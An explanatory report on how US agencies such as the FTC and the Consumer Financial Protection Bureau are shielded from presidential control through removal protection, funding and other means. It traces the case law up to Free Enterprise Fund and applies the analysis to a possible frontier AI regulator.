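# Removal Protection, Independent Funding and How Far a US Frontier AI Regulator Could Be Insulated from the President

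## What makes a federal agency independent of the President?

An independent US federal agency is one whose heads Congress meant to protect from being fired at will by the President. Congress created the first modern one, the Interstate Commerce Commission, in 1887, and dozens have followed. Two of them show the main ways of providing this protection. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), created in 1914, polices unfair competition and the deception of consumers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (the Bureau), created by the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, regulates consumer loans and other consumer financial products.

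Congress may one day create a frontier AI regulator, meaning a federal body with binding authority over the developers of the most capable AI systems. If that body could stop a company from training or releasing a system, a President who disagreed with it could very probably replace its heads under *Trump v. Slaughter*, which the Supreme Court decided on 29 June 2026. Other ways of insulating an agency from the President therefore matter more than they did before the ruling.

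### Powers and officers

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it by statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Law Primer* (2014) explains that an agency can issue rules with the force of law only if Congress grants it that power. General statutes such as the Administrative Procedure Act set out the steps an agency must follow to issue them.

The original FTC Act, which HistoryCentral reproduces as *Federal Trade Commission* (1914), declared "unfair methods of competition" unlawful and directed the new commission to prevent them. Before ordering a company to stop, the commission had to serve a complaint, wait at least thirty days, hold a hearing and put its findings in writing. If the company ignored the order, the commission had to ask a federal court of appeals to enforce it. A statute that let a regulator halt a training run would likewise need to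 specify which developers are covered, what triggers an order, what hearing they get and who goes to court if they refuse.

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court called work of this kind executive power, which Article II of the Constitution vests in the President. The majority wrote that an agency exercises this power whenever it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. An order to stop training an AI system fits that description closely. The "very probably" above is there because the Court declined to mark the outer bounds of executive power, and nobody has yet litigated over an AI regulator.

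People with such powers are "officers of the United States", a term the Supreme Court applied in *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Bd* (2010) to officials who exercise "significant authority" under federal law. Officers are either principal or inferior. The President appoints principal officers, such as cabinet secretaries and FTC commissioners, with the Senate's consent, and they answer to no superior but the President. Inferior officers also have significant authority, but a principal officer directs and supervises their work.

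An officer's rank determines who may appoint them. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) that Congress may let the President alone, the head of a department or a court appoint inferior officers without Senate consent. Congress let the Director appoint the Bureau's deputy director. Most of an agency's staff rank below both principal and inferior officers, as ordinary employees under civil-service law.

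### The means of control

Appointment is the President's most visible power over an agency, and he shares it with the Senate. Congress cannot choose the appointee for him, but it can limit who is eligible and how often seats open. Under the U.S. Code's *Federal Trade Commission established; membership; vacancies; seal*, no more than three of the five FTC commissioners may belong to the same party, a rule known as a partisan-balance requirement. Commissioners serve seven-year terms. The first five served three, four, five, six and seven years so that their seats would not all open at once, and anyone who fills a vacancy serves only the rest of the old term. Between two and four seats therefore expire in any four-year presidency, so a President who relied on expiry alone might not get to appoint a majority.

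A President can also control a commission by leaving seats empty. Some commissions cannot act without a quorum, a minimum number of members who must be in office or take part, so a President can halt them by making no nominations. The Senate can do the same by confirming nobody. The FTC Act partly guards against this by letting the remaining commissioners exercise all the commission's powers when a seat is vacant.

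The President can ordinarily remove an official at will, meaning at any time and for any reason or none. For-cause protection is a statute that allows removal only for stated reasons. Congress set the same reasons for the Bureau (U.S. Code, 2024) as for the FTC: "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Congressional Research Service observed in 2014 that courts had not settled how serious the conduct had to be, although Congress had indicated that it meant some type of misconduct and not a disagreement over policy. On that understanding, a protected commissioner could vote against the President's wishes and keep the job. The Supreme Court struck down the Bureau's protection in 2020 and the FTC's in *Slaughter*.

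The choice of chair matters at the FTC because the chair controls much of the agency's administration. In 1914 the commissioners elected their own chair, but a 1950 reorganisation plan, printed below the statute in the U.S. Code, gave that choice to the President. The plan also made the chair, rather than the full commission, responsible for hiring and supervising staff, distributing work and spending funds. The commissioners still approve the heads of major units and divide the money among major programmes, and the chair must follow their general policies.

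When President Trump returned to office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. The Supreme Court recounted that he named a new chair on his first day, and that the previous chair, Lina Khan, resigned her seat a few weeks later, as is customary. Until she left, the chair he had chosen ran the staff while Democrats still held a majority, without Trump having to fire anyone.

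The President and Congress both influence agency funding. Most agencies send their budget requests to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the Executive Office of the President, which may change them before they reach Congress. Congress then passes an appropriation, a law that authorises spending public money from a given source for given purposes. Some statutes limit the President's control over budget requests. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of the Social Security Administration, whose budget the President must pass on to Congress "without revision". Other agencies send their requests to Congress and OMB at the same time.

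An agency with independent funding receives money under a standing law, from fees or another body's income, and needs no yearly vote by Congress. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, draws its money from the Federal Reserve, the central bank. In *Seila Law LLC v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, the Cato Institute, a libertarian critic of the Bureau, objected that this left Congress with no "power of the purse" over it. Independent funding does weaken Congress's control over an agency at least as much as the President's.

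The White House also reviews agency rules. Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton issued in 1993, requires executive agencies to send their significant rules to an office within OMB, in draft and in final form. Each rule must come with an assessment of its costs and benefits and an explanation of how it promotes the President's priorities. The order exempted independent agencies from this review, though they still had to file an annual plan of their most important rules. This exemption is weak insulation because it came from the order rather than a statute, so a later President can withdraw it.

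OMB also clears what agencies tell Congress, including testimony and comments on bills. By statute, however, nobody in the government may require a few financial regulators, including the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Federal Reserve Board, to submit testimony for approval, provided they state that the views are their own.

Lawsuits matter most to an agency whose targets can afford to resist. Unless a statute provides otherwise, the Department of Justice conducts the government's litigation, so the President can decide through the Attorney General which cases to bring and which to drop. Congress has made exceptions, but they vary widely in scope. The regulator of federal credit unions may go to court without the department only when it seeks to dissolve one. The FTC may argue its own case even in the Supreme Court, if the Solicitor General, the government's lawyer there,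 either authorises it or declines to represent it. If a frontier AI regulator could not sue on its own and a developer kept training in defiance of its order, the President could leave the order unenforced by deciding against a lawsuit.

The last of these means of control is control over staff, and it reaches furthest down, to the people who read the filings, inspect the company and draft the complaint. The FTC Act gave the commission authority to hire its own lawyers, experts and examiners and to set their pay. Under the U.S. Code's *Establishment of the Bureau of Consumer Financial Protection*, general federal law on officers and employees applies to the Bureau except where Congress has expressly provided otherwise. That general law leaves a President some control over staff. *Testing the Independence Hypothesis* (2025), an article in the *Administrative Law Review*, reports that President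 Trump reclassified thousands of federal employees on his first day in office in 2025 so that he could fire them more easily.

The table sets an ordinary executive agency beside the FTC and the Bureau as Congress first designed them.

| Means of control | Ordinary executive agency | FTC (1914) | The Bureau (2010) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appointment | President chooses one head; Senate consents | President chooses five commissioners for seven-year terms, at most three from one party; Senate consents | President chooses one Director for a five-year term; Senate consents |
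| Removal | President, at will | President, for three stated causes | President, for the same three causes |
| Choice of chair | No chair | Commissioners elect one (the President chooses since 1950) | No chair; the Director also picks the deputy |
| Budget | OMB may revise the request; Congress votes the money | Congress votes the money | Federal Reserve supplies the money without a yearly vote |
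| White House review of rules | Yes, for significant rules | None existed in 1914; exempt under the 1993 order | Exempt under the 1993 order |
| Lawsuits | Department of Justice | Commission itself asks the courts to enforce its orders | Bureau sues in its own name, with its own lawyers |
| Staff | Agency head, under civil-service law | Commission hires | Director hires, within general employment law |

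When Congress created the Federal Trade Commission in 1914, it divided authority among five commissioners and kept control of the agency's annual funding. For the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, it chose a single director with a term longer than a President's and gave up its yearly vote on funding. Cuaresma, who worked at the Bureau from 2012 to 2015, argues in *Commissioning the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* that this second design backfired and made the Bureau more political.

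### Why removal became the test

Most legal writing defines an agency's independence by limits on the President's power to remove its leaders, although removal is only one of many means of control. A 2012 survey of the executive branch by the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, described independence, in the sense that goes with for-cause protection, as "independence from political interference, particularly removal by the President." Ballotpedia's *U.S. Supreme Court rules 6-3 for presidential removal of independent agency commissioners* instead defines independent agencies by location, as those outside the cabinet departments and the Executive Office of the President, and counts about 80 with features of independence.

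The emphasis on removal protection is practical, because a President appoints an official once and sees the budget once a year, but the threat of dismissal bears on every decision in between. The power to dismiss also lets the President regain much of the control that the other protections deny him. An agency head who fears being fired has good reason, when the President asks, to submit rules for White House review despite being exempt and to drop a case the agency has authority to bring. *Slaughter* has therefore made the remaining protections both more important and easier to get around.

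The Court held that Congress may not give FTC commissioners removal protection, and it denied that agencies like the FTC are independent of the President. "Independent agency" is still a usable name for the design Congress intended, whether or not the protection survives. Ballotpedia therefore slightly overstates the ruling when it says the Court rejected the Administrative Conference's definition.

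Even as a description of an agency's design, though, the removal test does not always fit. In *Deconstructing Independent Agencies*, Datla and Revesz reported that independent agencies are usually defined as those whose heads enjoy, "or are believed to enjoy", for-cause protection. The best-known agency whose heads are only believed to have this protection is the SEC, which regulates the securities markets and whose statute does not mention removal.

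In *Free Enterprise Fund*, both sides agreed that SEC commissioners had the same protection from removal as FTC commissioners, and the Supreme Court majority accepted this. Justice Breyer wrote in dissent that it was "certainly not obvious" that they did, as quoted in the National Law Review's *Can the President say "You're Fired!" to an SEC Commissioner?* Lower courts had inferred from the SEC's structure that Congress must have intended this protection, much as the Supreme Court had done in 1958 for a commission that settled war claims. In *Jarkesy v. SEC Rapid Reaction*, Grouev still described the question as undecided and criticised a later ruling against the SEC for assuming the answer.

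Such an understanding lasts only while Presidents respect it. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes, had a reputation for independence, but its statute did not protect members from removal. *Testing the Independence Hypothesis* recounts that President Trump, on his third day in office in 2025, asked three of the board's members to resign or face dismissal.

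## How was the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau built to resist political control?

When Congress created the Bureau in 2010, it relied much less on custom to protect the agency's independence than it had with the SEC or the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. It wrote into the statute the Director's protection from dismissal, the Bureau's funding source and its right to testify to Congress without White House approval. The law's sponsors were reacting to the 2008 financial crisis, which they blamed partly on federal regulators who had paid too little attention to borrowers.

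### What had gone wrong before 2008

Several federal agencies had some responsibility for consumer lending, but it was not the main job of any of them. In her 2007 essay *Unsafe at Any Rate*, Elizabeth Warren, then a Harvard law professor, wrote that the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Office of Thrift Supervision each had some power to curb predatory loans, but that their main mission was to keep financial institutions stable. In her account, they therefore watched bank profits closely and paid much less attention to the effect on customers. Protecting borrowers can conflict with keeping banks stable, because a loan with hidden fees may be bad for the borrower and good for the bank.

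Oversight also depended on the type of lender, not the type of loan. Warren reported that regulated banks and thrifts (savings institutions) issued 23% of subprime mortgages in 2005, and that bank holding companies, under different federal oversight, issued another 25%. The remaining 52% came from companies with no federal supervision. A lender could change its regulator by changing its legal form, and some credit unions had recently become banks to do so. Regulators knew that if they pushed a lender too hard, it could switch to another regulator.

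A regulator that depends on fees may also lose income when a large lender moves elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2026) notes that financial regulators outside the yearly appropriations process are generally funded by investment income or by fees from the institutions they regulate.

The Senate Banking Committee sent the full Senate the bill that became its version of the reform. In its report, *The Restoring American Financial Stability Act of 2010* (2010), the committee concluded that bank regulators' failure "to give sufficient consideration to consumer protection" had helped bring down the financial system. Supporters of the Bureau quoted this passage in *The Financial Services Industry's Misguided Quest to Undermine the Consumer Financial Protection* (2011).

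Congress was another source of pressure. Legislators can use a yearly appropriation to cut an agency's money, reserve it for particular work or forbid a particular rule. Warren noted that the financial industry was routinely among the top three contributors to national campaigns and had given $133 million over five years. A lender that lost an argument with its regulator could take the matter to the legislators who voted on the regulator's budget.

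The bank regulators had failed to protect consumers even though their funding did not depend on Congress's yearly appropriations vote. Financial Advisor's *Warren Says Consumer Bureau Foes Should Look at Bank Behemoths* reported that the Federal Reserve, the Comptroller's office and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation all had guaranteed funding outside that process. The crisis is therefore better evidence for giving consumer protection to a separate agency than for keeping that agency's budget away from Congress. The case for independent funding had to rest on what lobbying might later do to the new agency. Rachel Barkow, a law professor who has written about shielding agencies from the industries they regulate, said in the same article that financial regulators are often "too accountable to political interests."

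### From a commission to a single director

Warren proposed a Financial Product Safety Commission, modelled on the Consumer Product Safety Commission, an independent agency that can set safety standards for household goods and ban dangerous ones. Her commission would have reviewed mortgages, credit cards and similar products, and could have required lenders to change dangerous ones before selling them. The Tobin Project, a research organisation on whose steering committee she sat, described the proposed body as an independent commission. According to *Financial Product Safety Commission notes and sources* (2009), bills to create it went to committees in both chambers of Congress.

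On 30 June 2009, the Obama administration sent Congress its own bill to create a Consumer Financial Protection Agency. In the U.S. Treasury's release that day, *Administration's Regulatory Reform Agenda Moves Forward* (2009), Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner promised that consumer protection would have "an independent seat at the table" among financial regulators. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2011) later wrote that President Obama had asked for it to have the same independence and accountability as the other banking agencies, and enough money to do its work.

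*Comparison of Consumer Financial Protection Agency Bills*, published by the Center for Responsible Lending, an advocacy group that wanted a strong agency, listed a director in the administration, House and Senate versions. In all three, the President would appoint the director and the Senate would confirm the appointment. A bill that included a director could still create a commission, since the director could chair it or serve only until it took over.

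The versions differed more over funding. The administration proposed fees on the financial system, and the Senate chose money from the Federal Reserve. The Center for Responsible Lending described the House's version as a mix of appropriations, fees from regulated companies and some Federal Reserve money, although the group's own comparison had mentioned only the Federal Reserve money. The group backed the Senate's language because it expected big banks to have less influence over an agency funded by the Federal Reserve.

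The House passed its bill on 11 December 2009, and the Senate passed its version on 20 May 2010 after substituting the text of a bill by Senator Christopher Dodd. A conference committee then reconciled the two, and Obama signed the result on 21 July 2010 (Congressional Research Service, 2010). The law put a single Director in charge of an independent bureau inside the Federal Reserve System. Supporters of a free-standing agency with full power over its own rules had to accept a council of other regulators that could veto those rules, but they secured funding that neither the industry nor the appropriations committees controlled.

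A single director can issue a rule without winning over colleagues, which suited people who wanted a vigorous agency. Critics had good reason to prefer five commissioners, because a majority must agree before a commission acts and a partisan-balance requirement guarantees the minority party some seats. Warren had first proposed a commission, but by 2011 the Bureau's opponents were demanding one. That June, the House Financial Services Committee, in *Responsible Consumer Financial Protection Regulations Act of 2011* (2011), recommended a bill to replace the Director with a five-person commission.

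### The protections in the statute

*Title X* (2010), the part of the Dodd-Frank Act that created the Bureau, gave the Director a five-year term and let him stay on until a successor took office, so a Director could outlast the President who chose him. The Senate confirmed Rohit Chopra, President Biden's nominee, on 30 September 2021, according to the Bureau's financial report in GAO's *Financial Audit* (2024). A full term would have lasted until the end of September 2026, twenty months into the next presidency.

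The removal clause was meant to make the new President wait those twenty months, unless one of the three stated causes for dismissal applied. Without it, the long term would have been only a limit on how long a Director could serve before the President had to choose again. (By Chopra's time *Seila Law* had already removed the protection, so his dates illustrate only what Congress intended in 2010.)

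The U.S. Code's *Funding; penalties and fines* requires the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors to transfer to the Bureau whatever amount its Director determines to be "reasonably necessary", up to a yearly cap. The House and Senate appropriations committees may not review that money, so legislators cannot use an annual budget review to punish the Bureau for a rule or attach conditions to its funding.

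To limit White House control over the Bureau's budget, Congress required the Director to send OMB copies of the Bureau's financial plans and forecasts but not to obtain its consent. Congress also exempted the money from apportionment, the process by which OMB releases an agency's funds in portions over the year. The Bureau may keep what it does not spend, so a Director can build up a reserve. Under the U.S. Code, the transfers are not "Government funds or appropriated monies". The funding was still challenged as unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court rejected the challenge in 2024.

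Funding the Bureau through the Federal Reserve instead of congressional appropriations changed who decided how much money it received, but had little effect on the federal budget as a whole. The Federal Reserve normally passes its net income to the Treasury, so the Congressional Research Service treats a dollar for the Bureau as having the same net cost from either source.

Title X also let the Bureau send testimony and legislative recommendations to Congress without anyone's prior approval, much as the SEC and the Federal Reserve Board can. If a President supported a bill to weaken the Bureau, the Director could tell Congress why it was a mistake without OMB editing the testimony first.

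Placing the Bureau inside the Federal Reserve risked putting it under the control of one of the bank regulators that Warren had faulted. Congress therefore forbade the Board of Governors to intervene in the Bureau's examinations or enforcement actions, to appoint, direct or remove its staff, or to delay its rules. The Congressional Research Service describes the Bureau as operating entirely independently of the Federal Reserve, except for a shared inspector general whom the Federal Reserve's chair appoints.

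Congress also let the Director set staff pay, and required pay and benefits at least comparable to those at the Federal Reserve Board. Good pay provides modest insulation by helping the agency keep staff whom the industry wants to hire. A frontier AI regulator would compete with developers for the same engineers, so it would need at least this much freedom over salaries.

### The original funding formula

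Congress tied the cap to the Federal Reserve System's total operating expenses in 2009, which were $4.98 billion. The limit was 10% of that sum in fiscal year 2011, 11% in 2012 and 12% from 2013 onwards:

- 2011: 10% × $4.98 billion = $498 million
- 2012: 11% × $4.98 billion = $547.8 million
- 2013: 12% × $4.98 billion = $597.6 million

After 2013 the cap rose each year with an official index of the cost of employing state and local government workers. By fiscal year 2024 it had reached $785.4 million, according to the Bureau's report in the GAO audit. That was about 31% higher than in 2013, an average increase of roughly 2.5% a year.

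Because the formula used 2009 expenses, the Federal Reserve could not lower the cap by spending less in later years. Indexing could not lower it either, because the statute counted only increases. However, the formula did not account for the amount of lending or the number of companies the Bureau had to supervise, and Congress could always change it by ordinary statute, as it did in 2025 when it cut the percentage from 12% to 6.5%.

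Congress authorised up to $200 million a year in ordinary appropriations through 2014 if the Director reported that the Bureau's transfers from the Federal Reserve were too small. The Bureau never requested this money, which would have made it less independent because the funds would have been subject to apportionment and the usual restrictions on appropriations.

The Director chose how much to request, up to the cap. The Bureau requested $537 million in fiscal year 2020, 77% of the $696 million maximum, and $729 million in 2024, 93% of that year's maximum. The Congressional Research Service found that requests rose and fell with changes in leadership, and suggested that the Director's nearly sole control over the budget, combined with the funding structure, may explain the swings. The formula protected the Bureau's money from the appropriations committees, but a President who can fire the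 Director can also influence how much the Bureau requests.

### The checks Congress kept

The most unusual check on the Bureau is that the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of financial regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary, can veto its rules. The Council may set aside all or part of a final rule only if the rule would endanger the safety of the banking system or the stability of the financial system, not merely because it would reduce bank profits.

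Congress requires an agency represented on the Financial Stability Oversight Council to try in good faith to resolve its concerns with the Bureau before petitioning the Council to set aside a Bureau rule. The agency must file its petition within ten days of the rule's publication. The Council may suspend the rule for up to 90 days from filing while it considers the petition. Two-thirds of the members then serving must vote to set the rule aside, and each member voting to do so must represent an agency that has formally found that the rule would put the safety and soundness of the banking system or the stability of the financial system at risk. If the Council does not decide in time, the petition fails. Courts may review any decision to set aside a rule.

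The Council's veto covers the Bureau's regulations but not its lawsuits, so the Council could not use it to block an enforcement action against a particular lender. The veto lets regulators concerned with bank stability override the consumer regulator, which reflects the priority Warren had criticised. Its high threshold and short deadlines limit how often they could do so.

Other provisions made the Bureau explain its rules. Before proposing a rule, it had to consult the relevant bank regulators. If one objected in writing, the Bureau had to publish a description of the objection and any reasons for its response. It also had to consider a rule's costs and benefits for consumers and companies, including the risk that consumers would lose access to financial products. Within five years of a significant rule taking effect, it had to publish an assessment of how well the rule had worked.

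Congress also kept some oversight of the Bureau's money. The Director must appear before congressional committees twice a year with a report that includes a justification of the previous year's budget request. GAO, which works for Congress, audits the Bureau's accounts annually. Legislators could therefore question a Director about spending, but they could reduce it only by passing a law, which the President could veto.

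### The fight over the first director

None of these protections could help the Bureau get a Director. On 6 September 2011, more than a year after Dodd-Frank became law, the Senate Banking Committee held a hearing on Richard Cordray, Obama's nominee. Citizen Works' *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau/Dodd-Frank Act Update* (2018) recorded that Senate Republicans had vowed to block him until the administration agreed to three changes: funding the Bureau through yearly appropriations, replacing the Director with a five-member commission, and giving the Council more power to override the Bureau's rules.

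Each demand would have reversed a choice Congress had made the year before. Republicans held a minority of Senate seats and did not have the votes to amend the statute over Obama's objection. But the Senate's rules then required sixty votes to end debate on a nomination, so the minority could block any nominee for Director without passing legislation.

The vacancy also weakened the Bureau's independence from the President. The CFPB's *Program Summary by Budget Activity* (2011) explained that the Treasury Secretary could perform some of the Bureau's functions until a Director took office. The President can fire the Treasury Secretary at will. The statute provided for a deputy who could act in the Director's absence, but only the Director could appoint one, so the new agency had neither a Director nor a deputy.

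The same budget document projected that the Bureau's costs would rise from $142.8 million in fiscal year 2011 to $329.0 million in 2012. Independent funding let the Bureau grow while the Senate fought over its leadership, but the Bureau still lacked the legal authority that only a Director had. A statute for a frontier AI regulator could reduce this risk by giving an acting head full powers from the first day, although the President would gain influence if he chose that person.

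Obama installed Cordray in January 2012 through a recess appointment, which bypasses Senate confirmation. The Senate confirmed him in July 2013, three years after Congress created the post and before the Supreme Court ruled on the Bureau's structure. His opponents did not get the three changes they wanted. The Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)* reports that the Congress of 2013 and 2014 considered bills for a commission, yearly appropriations and a veto by simple majority of the Council. The 2014 edition of the U.S. Code still provided for a single Director with a five-year term.

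## How did the law on firing agency heads develop up to Seila Law?

Opponents of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau failed to persuade Congress to replace its single Director with a commission, but in 2020 the Supreme Court struck down the Director's protection from dismissal in *Seila Law*. The decision depended on whether the Constitution itself gives the President the power to fire officials or leaves Congress free to limit that power, a question Congress first debated in 1789.

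Apart from impeachment, the Constitution has no rule for removing officers the President appoints. Justice Elena Kagan pointed out in her *Seila Law* dissent that the delegates who drafted it in 1787 never discussed whether the President could fire such officers.

Both sides therefore argue from broader clauses. Supporters of presidential control cite Article II, which vests "the executive Power" in the President and requires him to take care that the laws are faithfully executed. They argue that a President who must answer for how officials carry out the law has to be able to dismiss them. Supporters of Congress cite Article I, which lets it make all laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out the government's powers. They reason that if Congress can create an office and define its duties, it can also set the grounds for firing the holder.

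### The debate of 1789

The First Congress debated who could fire a department head when it created the Department of Foreign Affairs. As the Supreme Court recounted in *Slaughter*, some members thought the Senate had to consent to a dismissal because it had consented to the appointment. Others thought Congress could choose who would have the power to dismiss. James Madison led a group who held that firing officials was part of the executive power and that Congress could not reduce that power.

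The draft bill described the Secretary of Foreign Affairs as "to be removable by the President". Madison's allies persuaded the House to delete those words because they implied that Congress was granting the power. The replacement clause presupposed the power and covered what would happen to the department's documents if the President removed the Secretary. The Senate agreed, and Congress did the same for the departments of War and the Treasury. Lawyers call the outcome the Decision of 1789.

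On one reading, Congress recognised that the President has a right to fire executive officials. Madison described the result that way in a letter to Thomas Jefferson, and some opponents accepted that they had lost. Senator Daniel Webster, who tried to change the rule by statute in the 1830s, admitted that practice and precedent had settled it.

Kagan defended the other reading, that the President could fire the Secretary only because Congress had chosen not to restrict him. She agreed that Congress had rejected the need for Senate consent, but thought it had never decided whether it could limit the President's power.

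The deletion only partly supports the first reading. A member who believed that Congress was free to choose could also have voted for a bill that let the President fire department heads. None of the three department heads had any protection from removal, so the votes could not show whether Congress thought it had the power to protect them.

Both sides have cited the work of the law professor Saikrishna Prakash. Kagan quoted his finding that Congress never endorsed the view that it lacked authority to modify the President's power. In *Slaughter*, Chief Justice John Roberts quoted a later article by Prakash and Aditya Bamzai to argue that Congress had implicitly recognised a constitutional power to remove executive officers. Both statements can be true, since Congress may be able to regulate a power that comes from the Constitution.

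The two justices also disagreed about the Comptroller of the Treasury, who settled the government's accounts. Madison told the First Congress that there might be strong reasons why such an officer should not serve at the President's pleasure. Kagan took this as evidence that Madison thought Congress could protect some financial officials. Roberts replied in *Seila Law* that Madison had proposed a fixed term during which the President could still remove the Comptroller.

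Roberts made the stronger argument about Madison's proposal, but Congress did give the Comptroller some independence. The President could fire him but could not overrule his settlements of public accounts, which Congress made final in 1795. Jefferson later wrote, as President, that he had no right to interfere with them.

### *Myers* and the Senate's veto

For more than seventy years Congress rarely challenged the President's power to fire officials, but it began to restrict that power during the Civil War. In 1863 Congress required the Senate's consent before the President could dismiss the Comptroller of the Currency, a new official with authority over banks, though it dropped the requirement a year later. The Tenure of Office Act of 1867 required the Senate's consent to dismiss any official the Senate had confirmed. Republicans in Congress passed it to stop President Andrew Johnson from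 undermining their policies in the defeated South, and his alleged breach of the Act became the basis for his impeachment.

In 1887 Congress repealed the Act, giving up the Senate's general veto over dismissals. In the same year it began to limit the President's reasons for dismissal when it created the Interstate Commerce Commission, whose members had the for-cause protection that Congress later gave the FTC.

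One surviving law, passed in 1876, required the President to get the Senate's consent before firing certain postmasters. President Woodrow Wilson fired Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without asking the Senate, and Myers sued for his lost pay.

In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court ruled against Myers and struck down the statute. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former President, reasoned that because no President can execute the laws alone, he must be able to choose the people who act for him and remove those for whom he can no longer be responsible. Taft relied heavily on the Decision of 1789, which he read as recognising that the President held the removal power by right, and he repeatedly called it "unrestricted".

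Taft's reasoning went much further than the dispute required. The 1876 law had given the Senate a share in the decision to fire, whereas a for-cause rule leaves the decision to the President but limits his reasons. The Congressional Research Service notes that *Myers* did not address for-cause rules, although its sweeping language made them look constitutionally suspect. The next major case concerned one such rule.

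### How *Humphrey's Executor* got around *Myers*

In 1931 President Herbert Hoover appointed William Humphrey to a seven-year term on the FTC. Humphrey, an unlikely champion of an independent regulator, had described the commission to the press as a "bureaucracy gone insane", and he reportedly vowed to approve only actions that would help business help itself.

President Franklin Roosevelt asked FTC commissioner Humphrey to resign in 1933. As Justice Clarence Thomas recounted in his *Seila Law* opinion, Roosevelt explained that their minds did not "go along together" on the commission's policies or administration. The FTC Act did not list policy disagreement as a cause for dismissal. Humphrey refused to resign, and Roosevelt fired him that October. Humphrey kept insisting that he was a commissioner until he died four months later, and the executor of his estate sued for his salary from the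 dismissal to his death.

In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the estate. It first held that the FTC Act allowed the President to remove a commissioner only for the causes listed. It then had to explain why such a limit was constitutional when, nine years earlier, it had called the President's removal power unrestricted.

Justice George Sutherland did this by dividing officials according to their work. He accepted that the President could fire "purely executive" officers, such as postmasters, at will, but treated anything broader in Taft's opinion as not binding. He argued that FTC commissioners were different because the commission exercised "no part of the executive power" that the Constitution vests in the President.

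Sutherland supported this by arguing that the commission assisted Congress when it investigated an industry and reported back, and assisted the court when it recommended remedies in an antitrust case. In the second role, it acted much like a master in chancery, an official whom a court appoints to work out the details of a case.

The commission's main work was harder to classify, because it brought charges against companies and then decided them. Sutherland observed that in doing so the commission filled in the details of a broad statutory standard, "unfair methods of competition", and he called this "quasi-legislative" because it resembled lawmaking. The commission also judged whether a company had broken that standard, which he called "quasi-judicial" because it resembled the work of a court. If the commission worked only for Congress and the courts, protecting its members from removal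 did not reduce the President's power, and *Myers* could still apply to postmasters and similar officials. Sutherland acknowledged a "field of doubt" between the two groups and left it for later cases.

The Court applied this reasoning again in *Wiener v. United States* (1958). Congress had set up a three-member War Claims Commission to decide compensation claims from people the enemy had imprisoned or interned in the Second World War. The statute did not mention removal, so when the President dismissed a member without cause, the Court first had to decide whether Congress had limited his power to remove members.

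In *Wiener v. United States* (1958), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Congress had limited the president's power to fire members of the War Claims Commission, even though the statute did not say so. The commissioners decided individual legal claims, and Justice Felix Frankfurter concluded that Congress could not have wanted them to do so under threat of dismissal. *Wiener* was an easier case than *Humphrey's* because the commission judged claims against a government fund and did not regulate anybody. It therefore did little to show that the same reasoning could protect an agency that prosecuted companies.

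### Why the "quasi" labels became a weakness

Sutherland's distinction depended on judges accepting that regulating private companies could fall outside the executive power. Even in 1935, that view was hard to reconcile with the FTC's power to order companies to stop a practice. Justice Robert Jackson complained in 1952 that judges used the word "quasi" to cover up their confusion.

Later decisions gradually reclassified this work as executive. As the Supreme Court recounted in *Slaughter*, it held in 1976 that suing to enforce the law is part of the President's duty to see the laws faithfully executed. In 1983 it explained that an agency regulating private conduct under a statute is exercising executive power, even if the result looks like legislation. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Court upheld job protection for an inferior officer but remarked that judges would now consider even the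 FTC's 1935 powers at least partly executive.

These rulings undermined the reasoning in *Humphrey's*. Sutherland had accepted that executive power belongs to the President, and had upheld the FTC's removal protection on the ground that the commission had no executive power. Once the Court called the same activities executive, his premise supported the President's power to remove commissioners.

Defenders of the FTC needed a different argument, and Kagan offered one in *Seila Law*. She accepted that agencies exercise executive power in everything they do. She argued that *Morrison* had replaced the labels for agency powers with a practical test of whether a limit on removal prevented the President from performing his own constitutional duties. Under that test, he would need to be free to fire his close military and diplomatic advisers, because they help him make policy in areas that the Constitution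 assigns to him. His duty towards a financial regulator was to see that it followed the law, and he could do that if he could fire its head for neglect or malfeasance.

Roberts thought the test had no real limit. He asked why, if for-cause protection leaves the President enough control over a regulator, it would not also leave him enough control over a general. Kagan answered that a President conducting a war needs people who will carry out his policy, while one enforcing a statute needs people who will obey the statute. Her distinction depends largely on enforcement being mechanical, but a regulator with limited staff makes policy when it chooses which companies to pursue and how hard.

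### *Free Enterprise Fund* and two layers of protection

The Court began openly narrowing *Humphrey's* in *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010). Congress had created the board to oversee the firms that audit public companies, and placed it under the SEC, whose commissioners could fire board members only for good cause. Everyone in the case assumed that the President could fire the commissioners only for cause.

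The Court objected to the combination because neither the President nor anyone who fully answered to him could decide whether there was good cause to fire a board member. If the President believed that a member had neglected his duty and the SEC disagreed, the President could not fire the member himself, and he could not fire the commissioners merely for reaching a different conclusion.

The Court solved the problem by removing the inner layer of protection, so the SEC could fire board members at will. It left the commissioners' own assumed protection alone and said it took no issue with for-cause limits in general. Kagan later relied on this to argue that *Free Enterprise Fund* had confirmed ordinary protections like those at the FTC and the Bureau.

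However, the opinion changed how the Court approached new designs. The Court treated the President's power to fire as the general rule and the earlier cases as exceptions, which it refused to extend to a "new situation". A design that departed from the traditional commission now had to overcome a presumption against it. Congress created the Bureau, with its single protected Director, less than a month later.

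### How a law firm challenged the Bureau's Director

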